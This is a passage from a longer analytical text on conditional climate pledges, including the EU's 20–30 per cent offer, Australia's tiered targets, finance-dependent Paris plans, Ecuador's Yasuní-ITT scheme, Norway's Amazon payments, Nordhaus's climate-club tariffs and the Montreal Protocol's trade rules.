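The table follows the UNFCCC's *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets to be implemented by Parties* (2011). Cuts are relative to 1990 unless the table gives another year.

| | Lower target | Higher target | Condition for the higher target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 20% | 30% | Other developed countries commit to "comparable" cuts, and developing countries contribute "adequately" according to their responsibilities and capabilities |
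| Switzerland | 20% | 30% | The same as the EU's |
| Norway | 30% | 40% | Major emitters agree on cuts in line with a limit of 2°C |
| Australia (from 2000) | 5% | 15% or 25% | For 15%, major developing economies "substantially" restrain emissions and advanced economies make commitments comparable to Australia's; for 25%, a global deal capable of stabilising greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million (ppm) or lower |
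| Russia | 15% | 25% | "Appropriate" credit for its forests, and legally binding obligations for all major emitters |
| New Zealand | none | 10–20% | A global agreement on a 2°C path, with comparable efforts by developed countries, suitable action by large developing ones, rules on land use and a broad carbon market |
| Japan | none | 25% | All major economies join a "fair and effective" framework and agree on "ambitious" targets |
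| Canada (from 2005) | none | 17% | Canada will align the figure with the final US target in enacted law |
| United States (from 2005) | none | 17% | The figure will follow from a law that Congress had yet to pass |

The UN Environment Programme observed in *The Emissions Gap Report* (2010) that most countries did not specify what would satisfy their conditions, so it was hard to tell which targets they would carry out. If all countries moved to their conditional pledges, the world would emit about 2 to 3 billion tonnes less in 2020. Without any pledges, emissions that year would be roughly 56 billion tonnes.

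Vague conditions also make it impossible to compute which offers are compatible, because nobody can check whether a framework is "fair and effective". The small island states eventually asked developed countries to drop their conditions and state single targets, according to UNFCCC's *Quantified economy-wide emission reduction targets by developed country Parties to the Convention* (2012).

### From 20 to 30 per cent

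The EU made its offer in 2007, when no other major developed emitter had announced a target for 2020. Skovgaard (2013), in *The Limits of Entrapment*, reconstructed the negotiations from documents and interviews with eight senior officials. Some in the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted a split target to give other countries an incentive. Others feared that it would leave the EU stuck at 20 per cent forever.

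On 9 January 2007, the German chancellor Angela Merkel and the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, agreed to push for the split target. EU leaders adopted it on 8 and 9 March. Governments had only two months to work out the costs, and finance and industry ministries had little influence. Poland and Italy doubted that the EU should go ahead of others, but the EU had long presented itself as a leader on climate, voters wanted action, and no leader wanted to be the one who refused. Skovgaard calls this entrapment, meaning that opponents of a policy find it hard to object when its supporters appeal to norms the opponents have endorsed. Ministers also left "comparable" and "adequately" undefined, which probably made the text easier to accept.

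At Copenhagen, the EU member states agreed that other countries' offers did not meet the conditions for moving to 30 per cent. They disagreed about whether to move anyway to rescue the talks. The British, French and Spanish leaders were in favour. Merkel wanted the United States to raise its offer first, and Barroso and the Polish and Swedish prime ministers were opposed. The Commission twice asked each leader how many tonnes their country could add, without result. No government outside the EU asked it to move to 30 per cent.

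In May 2010 the Commission confirmed that the conditions "have not yet been met", in a briefing carried by EUbusiness, *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010). Early drafts of its analysis had argued for a 30 per cent cut anyway, but other departments objected and the final version was neutral.

By then, the political conditions of 2007 had changed. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa had negotiated the Copenhagen Accord without the EU, so sceptics could say that leading by example had failed. Supporters of a deeper cut now argued that it would create jobs and reduce fuel imports. Poland would have appeared hypocritical if it had rejected the EU's role as a leader, but it could dispute these economic benefits without that risk. Finance and industry ministries had also learned from the long negotiations over the 20 per cent law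 how much climate policy could cost. The economic crisis left heads of government little time for the subject.

### What "comparable" left open

The EU did not choose a base year for comparing other countries' cuts with its own. Figures in the European Commission's draft staff paper *Unlocking Europe's potential in clean innovation and growth* (2010) show that the choice matters a great deal, though they leave out emissions from land use.

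| Target for 2020 | Compared with 1990 | Compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, lower target | 20% cut | 13% cut |
| EU, higher target | 30% cut | 24% cut |
| United States | 3% cut | 17% cut |
| Canada | 3% rise | 17% cut |
| Japan | 25% cut | 30% cut |
| Australia, highest target | 11% cut | 29% cut |
| Russia, higher target | 25% cut | 18% rise |

The American target was about a sixth of the EU's unconditional target when both were measured from 1990, but larger when they were measured from 2005. The Commission's staff judged it too low even on the 2005 baseline, because it fell short of the EU's higher target of 24 per cent and because the United States was better able to pay, had done less so far and emitted more per unit of output. They found Japan's target in line with the EU's criteria. These judgements are reasonable, but the EU was deciding whether the condition on its own offer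 had been met.

Countries could also count their emissions differently. Raman reports a World Resources Institute (WRI) estimate that Canada's target would allow emissions 3 per cent above 1990 levels, or 19 per cent above if the count included land use. WRI's *Comparability of Annex I Emission Reduction Pledges* concludes that there is no single perfect way to compare efforts. The Commission's staff calculated that developed countries' pledges added up to a cut of 12 to 18 per cent from 1990 levels. If countries could carry over unused Kyoto permits and claim generous credit for forests, the result could range from a 2 per cent cut to a 3 per cent rise.

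The word "adequately" was no clearer. China promised to cut its carbon emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent from 2005. With economic growth of 8 to 9 per cent a year, its emissions could still rise by 72 to 118 per cent. Economic models disagreed about whether the lower figure required any new effort. In four of five modelling studies presented in India, the country's emissions per unit of output fell by more than it had promised even without new climate policies.

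### Australia's three steps

The research institute IISD (2009) reported that Australia had added the 25 per cent step to its earlier offers by June 2009. Australia also attached figures to its conditions. Höhne, Hare and colleagues wrote in *No move to close the gap at Bangkok climate talks* that it was the only country that had done so in 2011, but they thought the conditions were still open to interpretation.

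Australia also had an official body, the Climate Change Authority, to assess the conditions. The table gives the main tests and the Authority's findings from *Global action and Australia's role* (2014).

| Australian cut | Main tests | Finding in February 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | Targets of advanced economies and actions of China and India are clear; major emitters' promises are credible; accounting rules are clear | Met |
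| 15% | Greenhouse gases on track to stabilise at 510–540 ppm; advanced economies' cuts total 15–25% below 1990; major developing economies make substantive, verifiable commitments | Unclear: the world was on track for about 550 ppm, and advanced economies for cuts of 12–18% |
| 25% | 450 ppm or lower; advanced economies cut at least 25% in total; major developing economies cut at least 20% below business as usual | Not met |

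From these figures, the Climate Change Authority could rule out the 25 per cent step with some confidence, but it wrote that readers might legitimately disagree about the 15 per cent step. The concentration of greenhouse gases depends on what countries do after 2020, so nobody could infer it from targets for 2020 alone. In its clause-by-clause assessment, *Global action to reduce greenhouse gas emissions* (2014), the Authority therefore marked the concentration test as partially met.

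Some industry groups said Australia's conditions for going beyond 5 per cent had not been met, because large developing economies had not promised substantial restraint. The Authority replied that this condition applied to the 15 per cent step, not to every move beyond 5 per cent. Many people also believed that the higher steps required a legally binding treaty, but the Authority disagreed.

The first step had a more basic flaw, because the government had said that it would not go beyond 5 per cent until three things had happened, but had not promised to do so once they had. The Authority's finding therefore did not oblige the government to do anything, although according to the Climate Change Authority's *Targets and Progress Review Final Report*, Australia had undertaken to announce by 30 April 2014 whether it would raise its target.

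In *Statement*, the Authority's chair, Fraser (2014), recommended a cut of at least 15 per cent. This advice took account of climate science, costs and what other countries were doing, as well as the conditions. By then, a new government under Tony Abbott had introduced a bill to abolish the Authority, according to AFP's *Climate body says Australia emissions target 'not credible'* (2014). The government said it would not change the target, according to International Business Times' *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review*. In May, the Australian Government's *Submission to the Ad-Hoc Working Group on the Durban Platform* (2014) described the government as "firmly committed" to 5 per cent. A year earlier, under the previous government, the Australian Government (2013) had urged countries with conditional targets to consider deeper cuts.

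### Why the offers moved so little

Vague wording is the most obvious explanation, but it probably did not decide the outcome. EU governments did not disagree about whether the conditions had been met at Copenhagen, and Australia's figures did not lead to a deeper cut. Vagueness did make it easier to do nothing, because other governments could not know what would trigger the EU's offer and the EU could stay at 20 per cent without breaking its word.

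The recession took up leaders' time and strengthened finance ministries, but it also made the promise cheaper to keep. In 2008, the Commission had expected the 20 per cent target and the accompanying renewable energy target to cost at least €70 billion a year by 2020. By 2010, its estimate was €48 billion for the 20 per cent target and €81 billion for 30 per cent. The 30 per cent target would therefore have cost only about a sixth more than leaders had once accepted for 20 per cent. However, companies had less money to invest. Skovgaard concludes that the crisis deepened divisions but did not by itself rule out the higher target. Australia, which avoided a recession, also kept its lowest target.

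Governments may also never have meant to use their higher offers. Some clearly did intend to, since Germany originally preferred 30 per cent and Britain wanted to move to it before Copenhagen. But a conditional offer can win the votes of both people who want the deeper cut and people who expect the condition to fail. Other countries also had reason to doubt the EU's offer, because it had made a conditional offer of 15 per cent before the 1997 Kyoto conference and ended up with a target of 8 per cent.

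Other countries probably failed to respond because the offers were too small. Raising the EU's target from 20 to 30 per cent would have cut EU emissions in 2020 by about 0.56 billion tonnes, or 1 per cent of the projected world total. To match the higher target from a 2005 base, the United States would have had to cut about 0.5 billion tonnes more than it had pledged, so the EU was in effect offering little more than one tonne of cuts for each extra American tonne. In Coleman's example of a large economy, the others had to cut 19 tonnes for each tonne it cut. The US government also needed Congress to pass a climate bill, and a European promise worth 1 per cent of world emissions was unlikely to change many votes.

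One offer could still have triggered another. If the EU alone had moved to 30 per cent, developed countries' combined cut would have risen from about 12 to 15 per cent below 1990. That was the bottom of the range Australia required for its 15 per cent target, although it had other conditions too. The conditions for its 25 per cent target could not have been met, because even the highest pledges of all developed countries added up to a combined cut of only 18 per cent.

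### The EU's clause, rewritten

More precise conditions were at least thinkable. In 2011, the Dutch government called for a conditional EU target of 40 per cent for 2030, and PBL's *Greenhouse gas emission reduction targets for 2030* (2012), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, was meant to help define the conditions more concretely. A testable version of the offer for 2020 might have read as follows:

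> The EU will cut its emissions to 30 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, instead of 20 per cent, if the other developed countries' targets add up to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels and the developing countries' targets add up to at least 15 per cent below the projection annexed here. Only targets that countries file with the UN climate secretariat by 31 December 2010 count. For developed countries, the calculation uses the emission inventories they report to the secretariat, excluding forests and unused Kyoto permits. Three independent experts, whom EU leaders appoint in advance and cannot dismiss, will publish a final result by 31 March 2011. If both totals meet these thresholds, the EU will, without a further vote, withhold 1.4 billion emission permits from auction between 2013 and 2020 and raise its target for sectors outside the permit market from 10 to 16 per cent below 2005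 levels.

The two thresholds are the lower ends of the ranges the EU named when it filed its pledge. The Commission's 2010 analysis suggested the number of permits and the target for other sectors.

This condition would not have been met either. The other developed countries' pledges added up to about 9 to 13 per cent below 1990 levels, and those of developing countries came to 7 to 9 per cent below business as usual, by UNEP's median estimates. But every government could have seen how far short the pledges fell. The EU could also have added a smaller step, such as a 25 per cent cut in return for less from the others, so that partial progress would still have increased the EU's own cut.

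If EU leaders had named a measure, they would have had to say publicly what they expected of the United States. A threshold based on 1990 emissions would have implied a far larger cut than the 3 per cent the United States later offered. A threshold based on 2005 would have made the EU's own 20 per cent cut look modest and left out the steep fall in its eastern members' emissions after 1990.

Poland would have objected to the rules on data. It had many unused Kyoto permits and was willing to discuss 30 per cent only if it could count permits and forests towards the target. The EU could hardly have excluded both for other countries while allowing them for its own members. Russia had also made credit for its forests a condition of its offer, so the EU's offer and Russia's would have been hard to reconcile.

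A deadline would have taken away a bargaining tool. Most member states wanted to put off the decision until the Copenhagen summit to keep up the pressure on others. With a fixed date, they could not have held the offer back for a better moment, and once the offer lapsed, supporters of 30 per cent would have needed a new decision.

If independent experts had judged whether the condition was met, heads of government would have lost their discretion. Merkel could not have waited for a better American offer if the experts had found that the existing pledges were enough. If the experts had found that others had not done their part, leaders who wanted to move anyway would have had to argue against a published finding.

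The automatic consequence would have been the hardest to accept. The Commission estimated in 2010 that the deeper cut would cost an extra €33 billion a year by 2020 and raise the price of a permit from €16 to €30 a tonne. Poland, which later refused to consider withdrawing permits from the market, could have vetoed the whole decision in 2007. If Merkel and Barroso had insisted on making the deeper cut automatic, they might have secured only the 20 per cent target.

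## Making emission cuts depend on finance

At Copenhagen, rich countries made their higher targets depend mainly on what others did about emissions. Under the Paris Agreement, most conditional targets come from developing countries, and the conditions mostly concern money, technology and help building skills and institutions. Indonesia's plan is typical, with one target for its own efforts and a deeper one that depends on foreign support.

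Making cuts depend on finance changes the bargain, because no particular country owes the payment. The United States could have helped to trigger the EU's 30 per cent offer by raising its own target, but Indonesia's offer is open to any donor, so each donor can leave the payment to the others. Article 9 of the Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide finance, but it sets no amounts and assigns no shares. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, each rich country by contrast owes an assessed share to a common fund. The failed Antalya pact would not have filled this gap, because the UNFCCC draft reiterates that "support shall be provided" to developing countries but does not specify which country has to provide how much.

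### Free riding among donors

The game with unequal parties from the section on matching rates shows what happens when there are many possible payers. Suppose party 1 is a poor country and party 2 a rich one. Without payment, party 1 makes an effort of 0.2. Each further unit is worth 0.24 to party 2, so party 2 can gain by paying for more. If it pays the same price for every unit above 0.2, its best price is 0.12, and party 1 then raises its effort to 0.4. Party 2 pays 0.024 for a benefit of 0.048, and party 1 has a net gain of 0.012.

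If ten donors replace party 2 and each gets a tenth of the benefit, a donor acting alone does best to offer only 0.012 per unit, and party 1's effort stops at 0.22. If all ten make offers, each relies partly on the others, and party 1's effort still reaches only about 0.24. Together the donors would do best to offer 0.12, but each would prefer the others to pay. Making cuts depend on finance therefore moves the free-rider problem from cutting emissions to paying for the cuts.

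The poor country has a bad incentive too, because the more it promises unconditionally, the less it has left to sell.

### The first round of Paris plans

*Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* (Pauw, Castro and colleagues, 2020) analysed all 168 plans that countries had filed by the time of the study. The same researchers' summary for Devpolicy, *Conditions (and risks) attached* (2019), reports that 136 countries had made their plans partly or wholly conditional on support. That is about four in five plans, since the EU's members file one plan together.

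The conditions were often poorly defined. Pauw and colleagues urged countries to add credible cost estimates and investment plans so that donors could tell what their money would pay for. They also compared the costs with the $100 billion a year that developed countries had promised to mobilise by 2020. The full sum would have covered the wholly conditional plans, or only about 23 per cent of the cost of the partly conditional ones, which implies that the second group would cost roughly $430 billion a year.

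Pauw and colleagues ask in their title whether conditional plans are a "foothold for equity" or an "Achilles heel". On the first reading, conditions help poor countries, which have contributed little to global emissions, get money to cut their own. The least developed countries and small island states, which the Paris Agreement singles out for support, attached conditions more often than others. On the second reading, the agreement depends on cuts that will not happen if rich countries fail to pay.

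The pattern of aid gives some support to the second reading. In nearly every income group, more countries received climate aid than had asked for it in their plans, and the difference was largest among upper-middle-income countries. Donors apparently did not use the conditions to decide whom to help, so a country gained little by stating a condition.

Pauw and colleagues wanted governments to agree on what a country may make conditional. They expected most plans to have an unconditional core, which could include measures that cost nothing or save money. The rules that governments adopted for the Paris Agreement in 2018 do not deal with conditions. Governments were due to revisit the guidance in 2024, but in Antalya they still could not agree on the features of national plans, Chatterjee and Kung report.

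### How much now depends on finance

The UN climate secretariat's latest synthesis of national plans, issued in October 2026, covers 127 new plans representing 154 parties, according to Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient'* (2026). Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that the plans would cut global emissions by 6 per cent between 2019 and 2035, or by 9 per cent if countries also met their conditional targets. It puts the cut needed to limit warming to 2°C at 37 per cent, and to 1.5°C at 60 per cent.

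The UN Environment Programme's own estimates for 2025 are in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), and its estimates for 2026 are in the summary that Desdemona Despair reproduces.

| Estimate | Cut by 2035 | With conditional targets | Base year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate secretariat, October 2026 | 6% | 9% | 2019 |
| Environment Programme, 2025 | 12% | 15% | 2019 |
| Environment Programme, 2026 | 11% | 15% | 2025 |

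The Environment Programme gave its 2026 estimate, shown in the last row, only as a range. The table assumes that the two ends are the results without and with conditional targets, as in the previous year.

On these figures, the conditional part adds 3 or 4 percentage points to the cuts, or around 2 billion tonnes a year. The conditional pledges at Copenhagen would have added about as much. In the 2025 estimate, meeting the conditional targets as well as the unconditional ones lowered projected warming from 2.5°C to 2.3°C.

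The secretariat's 6 per cent may understate how much depends on finance. Its 2025 headline figure already gave some weight to conditional targets. For the 113 parties with new plans then, Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) reports average emissions of 32.1 billion tonnes in 2035, or 31.4 billion if all conditional targets are included, and treats unconditional targets alone as a separate case. If the 2026 headline figure is also an average, unconditional targets might bring a cut of only about 3 per cent, and the conditional part would be about twice as large as it appears.

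Other uncertainties are at least as important. In November 2025, Stiell still put the expected cut at about 12 per cent in *Message to Parties and observers NDC synthesis report update*. The estimate has since halved, partly because the United States left the Paris Agreement and partly because the secretariat has fewer missing plans to estimate.

Even if full finance enabled countries to meet every conditional target, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion tonnes above the lowest path that still returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

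### The money on offer

| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Developed countries' joint goal for 2020 to 2025 | $100 billion |
| Goal for 2035, with developed countries taking the lead | at least $300 billion |
| Costed needs in developing countries' plans, up to 2030 | $455–584 billion |
| All climate finance worldwide, 2023 and 2024 | $1.9 trillion |

Developed countries missed the first goal in 2020 and 2021. They exceeded it every year from 2022 to 2024, by a growing margin, according to an earlier draft of the Antalya pact from the UNFCCC. Much of this money came as loans, which a heavily indebted government may not regard as support. Governments adopted the second goal in Baku in 2024, again without dividing it among donors.

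Muser Press attributes the recent growth in worldwide climate finance largely to private investment in renewable electricity and household purchases of electric cars and heat pumps. This spending reduces emissions, but very little of it meets the conditions in poor countries' plans.

The published totals cannot be used to work out what one more tonne of cuts would cost a donor. Dividing the costed needs by the 2 billion tonnes that depend on finance gives a price of well over $200 a tonne, but the needs include adaptation and measures that countries may take without help.

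Adaptation competes for the same money. Public adaptation finance for developing countries fell from $28 billion in 2022 to $26 billion in 2023, while their needs are expected to exceed $310 billion a year by 2035, CarbonCopy reports. At the 2025 conference in Belém, governments set a goal of tripling adaptation finance by 2035, according to UNDP. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026) singles out several finance decisions from Antalya, which concern a work programme, the running of the Adaptation Fund, and the role of grants and cheap loans rather than new money for national plans.

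UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) lists reducing deforestation, planting forests and solar energy among the measures for which countries most need support. Forests are also the area where countries have the longest experience of offering emission cuts in return for payment.

### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007, President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, if other countries paid Ecuador to do so. The proposal was called Yasuní-ITT, after the three fields that hold the oil, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini. Ecuador asked for $3.6 billion over 13 years, half of what it expected to earn from the oil. It calculated that leaving the oil in the ground would avoid 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, so the price was just under $9 a tonne.

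Ecuador set up a trust fund with the UN Development Programme in 2010. Contributors received certificates, and Ecuador promised to return their money if it ever drilled. It also set a first threshold of $100 million by the end of 2011, and declared it met by counting pledges and debt relief as well as cash.

Correa gave up in August 2013. The fund had received $13.3 million, less than 0.4 per cent of the sum he had asked for, and donors had pledged roughly another $116 million. Ecuador began pumping oil from the area in 2016.

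No country had agreed to pay a particular share. Germany had seemed the most likely large donor until its development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused in 2010 because he did not want to set a precedent of paying governments not to do things. The price was probably not the main obstacle, since it was below what European companies were paying for emission permits when the fund opened.

Donors also had to trust every later Ecuadorian government. The certificates promised a refund if Ecuador drilled, but the refund would have to come from a government that had already broken its promise not to drill, and Correa had kept a backup plan for drilling throughout. The result was also hard to measure. If Ecuador left its oil in the ground, other producers would probably sell more, so emissions would fall by less than 407 million tonnes.

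In a referendum in August 2023, 59 per cent of voters in Ecuador chose to stop the drilling even without the money. The government began closing wells a year later and expected the work to take more than five years.

### Norway's payments for the Amazon

In 2008, Norway instead promised Brazil up to $1 billion by 2015 for reducing deforestation in the Amazon. The money went to the Amazon Fund, which Brazil's national development bank manages. The bank spends it on projects such as land registration, firefighting and sustainable farming.

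The amount that the fund could raise depended on satellite data from Brazil's space research institute. Each year, officials compared the area cleared with the average for an earlier ten-year period. They counted each hectare saved as 100 tonnes of carbon, or 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at $5 a tonne:

```
ceiling = (average area cleared − area cleared this year) × 367 × $5
```

Each hectare of avoided deforestation was therefore worth about $1,835. If deforestation was 5,000 square kilometres below the average, the fund could raise up to about $918 million for that year. Norway's $1 billion for the whole period covered a small part of the reductions. Norway had paid the full sum by the end of 2015.

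It is much less clear that Norway's payments reduced deforestation. Brazil had already cut annual deforestation from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 12,900 in 2008, partly through stricter policing and new protected areas. The baseline average included the earlier, worse years, so Norway partly paid Brazil for cuts it had already made.

Guyana provides better evidence of an effect. Norway made results-based payments there from 2010 to 2015. Anand Roopsind and two colleagues estimated in 2019 that tree loss during those years was 35 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Tree loss rose again after the payments ended. Guyana had little deforestation to begin with, so the same payments might achieve less in Brazil, where cattle and soy farmers have more to gain from clearing land.

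Norway's arrangement with Brazil protected Norway from paying for results that Brazil did not deliver. When deforestation rose in 2016, Norway cut its next payment by more than half. In 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that ran the fund, and Norway stopped paying. Brazil lost more than 10,000 square kilometres of forest in each of the next few years, so the prospect of losing the money did not restrain a government that wanted more land for farming. Norway resumed its support after President Lula da Silva revived the fund in 2023.

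Money can come too late even when the payer and price have been agreed. Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion in 2010, and ten years later the two countries agreed on a first payment of $56 million for results. Norway still had not paid by September 2021, when Indonesia cancelled the agreement. Norway paid after the two governments signed a new agreement in 2022.

### Why some offers brought in money

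The American match for the Global Fund, described in the first section, is a useful comparison because it also had a named payer and a clear price. The table includes it alongside the other cases.

| | Conditional Paris plans | Yasuní-ITT | Norway and Brazil | US match for the Global Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | any donor | any donor | Norway | the United States |
| Price | often unclear | $3.6 billion in total | up to $5 a tonne | $1 for every $2 from others |
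| What releases the money | each donor's own decision | each donor's own decision | a measured fall in deforestation | contributions from other donors |
| Outcome | no common count of payments | $13.3 million received by 2013 | $1 billion paid by 2015 | about $4.9 billion of a possible $6 billion committed for 2023–2025 |

In the two cases that brought in large sums, a single government had said in advance that it would pay. Its parliament could budget the money, and everyone else knew whom to blame if it did not arrive. Ecuador had to persuade dozens of governments, none of which looked worse than the others for refusing.

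Paying for measured results addresses a different fear, that the recipient will take the money and change course. Norway paid after satellites had recorded less deforestation, whereas Ecuador wanted money for a permanent promise. But a poor country must then fund the first cuts itself. A donor could advance part of the sum, at the risk of losing it.

The Global Fund's match does not depend on health results, although the fund considers performance when it pays out grants. The cap on the American share keeps the United States from having to finance the fund alone, and Norway's 20 per cent limit gives it the same protection in the new rainforest fund. An early donor to Ecuador's scheme had no such assurance. It would get its money back if Ecuador drilled, but until then it could be paying for an effort that few others had joined.

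These cases also differ in other ways. Brazil wanted to reduce deforestation before Norway paid for it, while Ecuador asked donors to outbid an oil industry. Norway is also rich and unusually willing to pay for forests, so having a named payer may reflect existing goodwill as much as create it.

A conditional target in a Paris plan could use all three features. Indonesia's conditional target for 2030 is about 11 percentage points deeper than its unconditional one, which amounts to roughly 325 million more tonnes of emissions cut. At a hypothetical price of $10 a tonne, the extra cut would cost about $3.2 billion in 2030. One donor could promise to pay a third, about $1.1 billion, if others agreed to cover the rest and independent reviewers confirmed the cut.

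The donor would then have to examine the baseline closely. Indonesia measures its cuts against its own projection of future emissions, which it has a reason to exaggerate. In the Amazon, the baseline was an average of past deforestation measured by satellite. This left it unclear whether Norway's money had caused the reductions, but it prevented Brazil from inventing them.

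## Penalising countries that stay outside

Donors can pay a reluctant country to cut its emissions, but other countries can also penalise it for refusing. In most of the agreements described so far, they can do so only by making smaller cuts themselves, which harms everyone else as well as the free rider.

In the game the students in Istanbul played, three parties that contribute all their points get 24 each, while a fourth that contributes nothing gets 44. If the three stop contributing, all four drop to 20. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this an internal penalty, because the parties can punish each other only with moves in the same game. An external penalty comes from another relationship, usually trade.

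Suppose each member can restrict trade with an outsider in a way that costs the outsider 5 points and the member nothing. With three members, the fourth party gets 29 by staying out and 32 by joining, so it joins even though the members have not reduced their contributions. With two members, the next party gets 26 by staying out and 24 by joining, so it stays out. A small club therefore needs a harsher penalty per member than a large one.

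### Nordhaus's club

Members of Nordhaus's club keep their carbon prices at or above an agreed target and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. A country joins if

```
extra cost of cutting emissions − extra climate damage avoided at home
     <  tariff loss if it stays out + tariff gain if it joins
```

The left side is the net cost of joining before any tariffs. It is positive because most of the benefit of a country's cuts goes to other countries. The tariff gain arises because foreign exporters lower their prices to keep selling to a country that charges a small tariff.

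Nordhaus works through the United States' decision whether to join, with a target price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide and a tariff of 4 per cent, assuming that all other high-income countries have joined. The amounts are in billions of dollars a year for the 2011 economy.

| | US stays out | US joins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −0.3 | −11.9 | −11.6 |
| Climate damage avoided | 7.3 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
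| Total without a tariff | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| Effect of the tariff | −15.6 | 36.7 | 52.3 |
| Total with the tariff | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

The United States loses $8.2 billion a year by joining a club without a tariff, but gains $44.1 billion if the club has one. Much of this gain comes from American tariffs on the remaining outsiders and would disappear if everybody joined. Even then, the United States would have a reason to stay, because if it alone left, a tariff of only 2 per cent would cost it about $10 billion, slightly more than it would save by cutting emissions less.

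### How many regions join

The model divides the world into 15 regions. Nordhaus combined four target prices, each equal to the assumed worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions, with 11 tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. He looked for memberships that no group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving together.

| Target price per tonne | Emission cut if all regions join | Without a tariff | With a tariff |
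|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | nobody joins | all join at 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | nobody joins | 9 regions at 1%, all 15 at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | nobody joins | about 3 regions at 2%, 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | nobody joins | about 4 regions at 9%, not all even at 10% |

The figures of about 3 and 4 are averages, because the membership kept changing in those cases.

In Nordhaus's model, no country joins without a tariff, which is even less cooperation than in Barrett's coalition model, where a few countries cooperate. When Nordhaus started with the group of countries that had Kyoto Protocol targets, again without a tariff, that group also broke up.

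High carbon prices are a problem because the cost of cutting emissions rises much faster than the price, while the harm a given tariff does to an outsider stays the same. If costs rise with the square of the cuts, raising the price from $25 to $100 multiplies the American net cost of joining by 16, to roughly $130 billion. At medium tariff rates, a target of $100 even produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a target of $50, because so few regions joined that outsiders faced little penalty.

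These thresholds are out of date. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190, far above the range in the model. Clean energy has also become much cheaper, which lowers the cost of joining. These changes have opposite effects on the tariff a club would need, so it is unclear how high that tariff would have to be today.

Members would also disagree about the carbon price. If each tonne of emissions causes $25 of damage worldwide and the tariff is 5 per cent, South Africa would do best with a target price of $9, China with $14, the United States with $28 and the EU with $38. Even South Africa would rather accept $18 than have no agreement. A club could start with a modest price that every member would accept, but the EU might think such a low price hardly worth a trade dispute.

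### Objections to the tariff

The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus concedes that a tariff on all goods conflicts with existing treaties, and he thinks that justifying it under one of their exceptions would undermine its legitimacy. He would instead amend international trade law to permit the tariff and prohibit retaliation, but a country that expects to pay the tariff has little reason to support such an amendment.

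In the example above, the United States would still gain from joining if outsiders retaliated, unless the retaliation cost it more than $44.1 billion a year. Smaller economies are less able to absorb such losses, and a trade conflict may spread to other issues. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) points out that a penalty must be severe to work, but that countries find severe threats harder to believe. He also asks who would have the right to decide what each country owes. If outsiders consider the agreement unfair, the penalty may simply start a trade war. Nordhaus himself would link climate policy to trade only if the benefits clearly justified the danger to the trading system.

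Poor countries have the strongest case that the penalty is unfair. Nordhaus would exempt them until they reach middle income, but this does not help India or South Africa. In the 40 combinations with a tariff, India joined in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for Canada. South Africa's economy is so carbon-intensive that it must either make expensive emissions cuts or face the tariff.

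Other members could compensate such countries, but Nordhaus leaves payments out of the model because he fears endless haggling. Suppose three regions share a gain of 300 equally, and a majority decides. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, which can then offer one of them a better deal. Such haggling is a risk if members can reopen the division at any time, but they could instead tie payments to a fixed formula.

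Members may also be tempted to waive the tariff for an ally or an important supplier. Barrett describes a similar weakness in the Kyoto Protocol, whose members could suspend a country from trading emission permits. Suspending a large seller would have raised the price of permits, so countries that needed to buy them had a reason to object. Nordhaus replies that a small tariff benefits the country that charges it. This is true of the economy as a whole in his model, but companies that depend on the imports would still lobby for exemptions. Members that profit from taxing outsiders may also be reluctant to let them join.

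### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have already used trade restrictions to support an environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At the time, manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

UNEP's *Article 4* sets out the trade rules. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the first group of controlled substances from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban exports of those substances to non-members. They were also to list products that contained the substances and stop importing those products from non-members. A third step would have covered goods made with the substances but not containing them, but experts found this was not feasible and the members never adopted it. A non-member could avoid the bans without joining the treaty if it obeyed the treaty's limits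 and reported its data.

A country that stayed outside the treaty risked losing its customers and suppliers, and the risk grew with every new member. Barrett reports that members never had to impose the restrictions. Other countries could believe the threat because, if members had kept importing CFCs, production would have moved abroad and the members' own cuts would have achieved less. According to Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, negotiators later disagreed about whether the rules were meant mainly to attract members or to stop industry from moving.

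Developing countries got more time, although they had to reach the same final limits. In 1990, the members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of complying. Rich countries' shares follow the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget, which avoids the haggling Nordhaus fears. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed on the fund.

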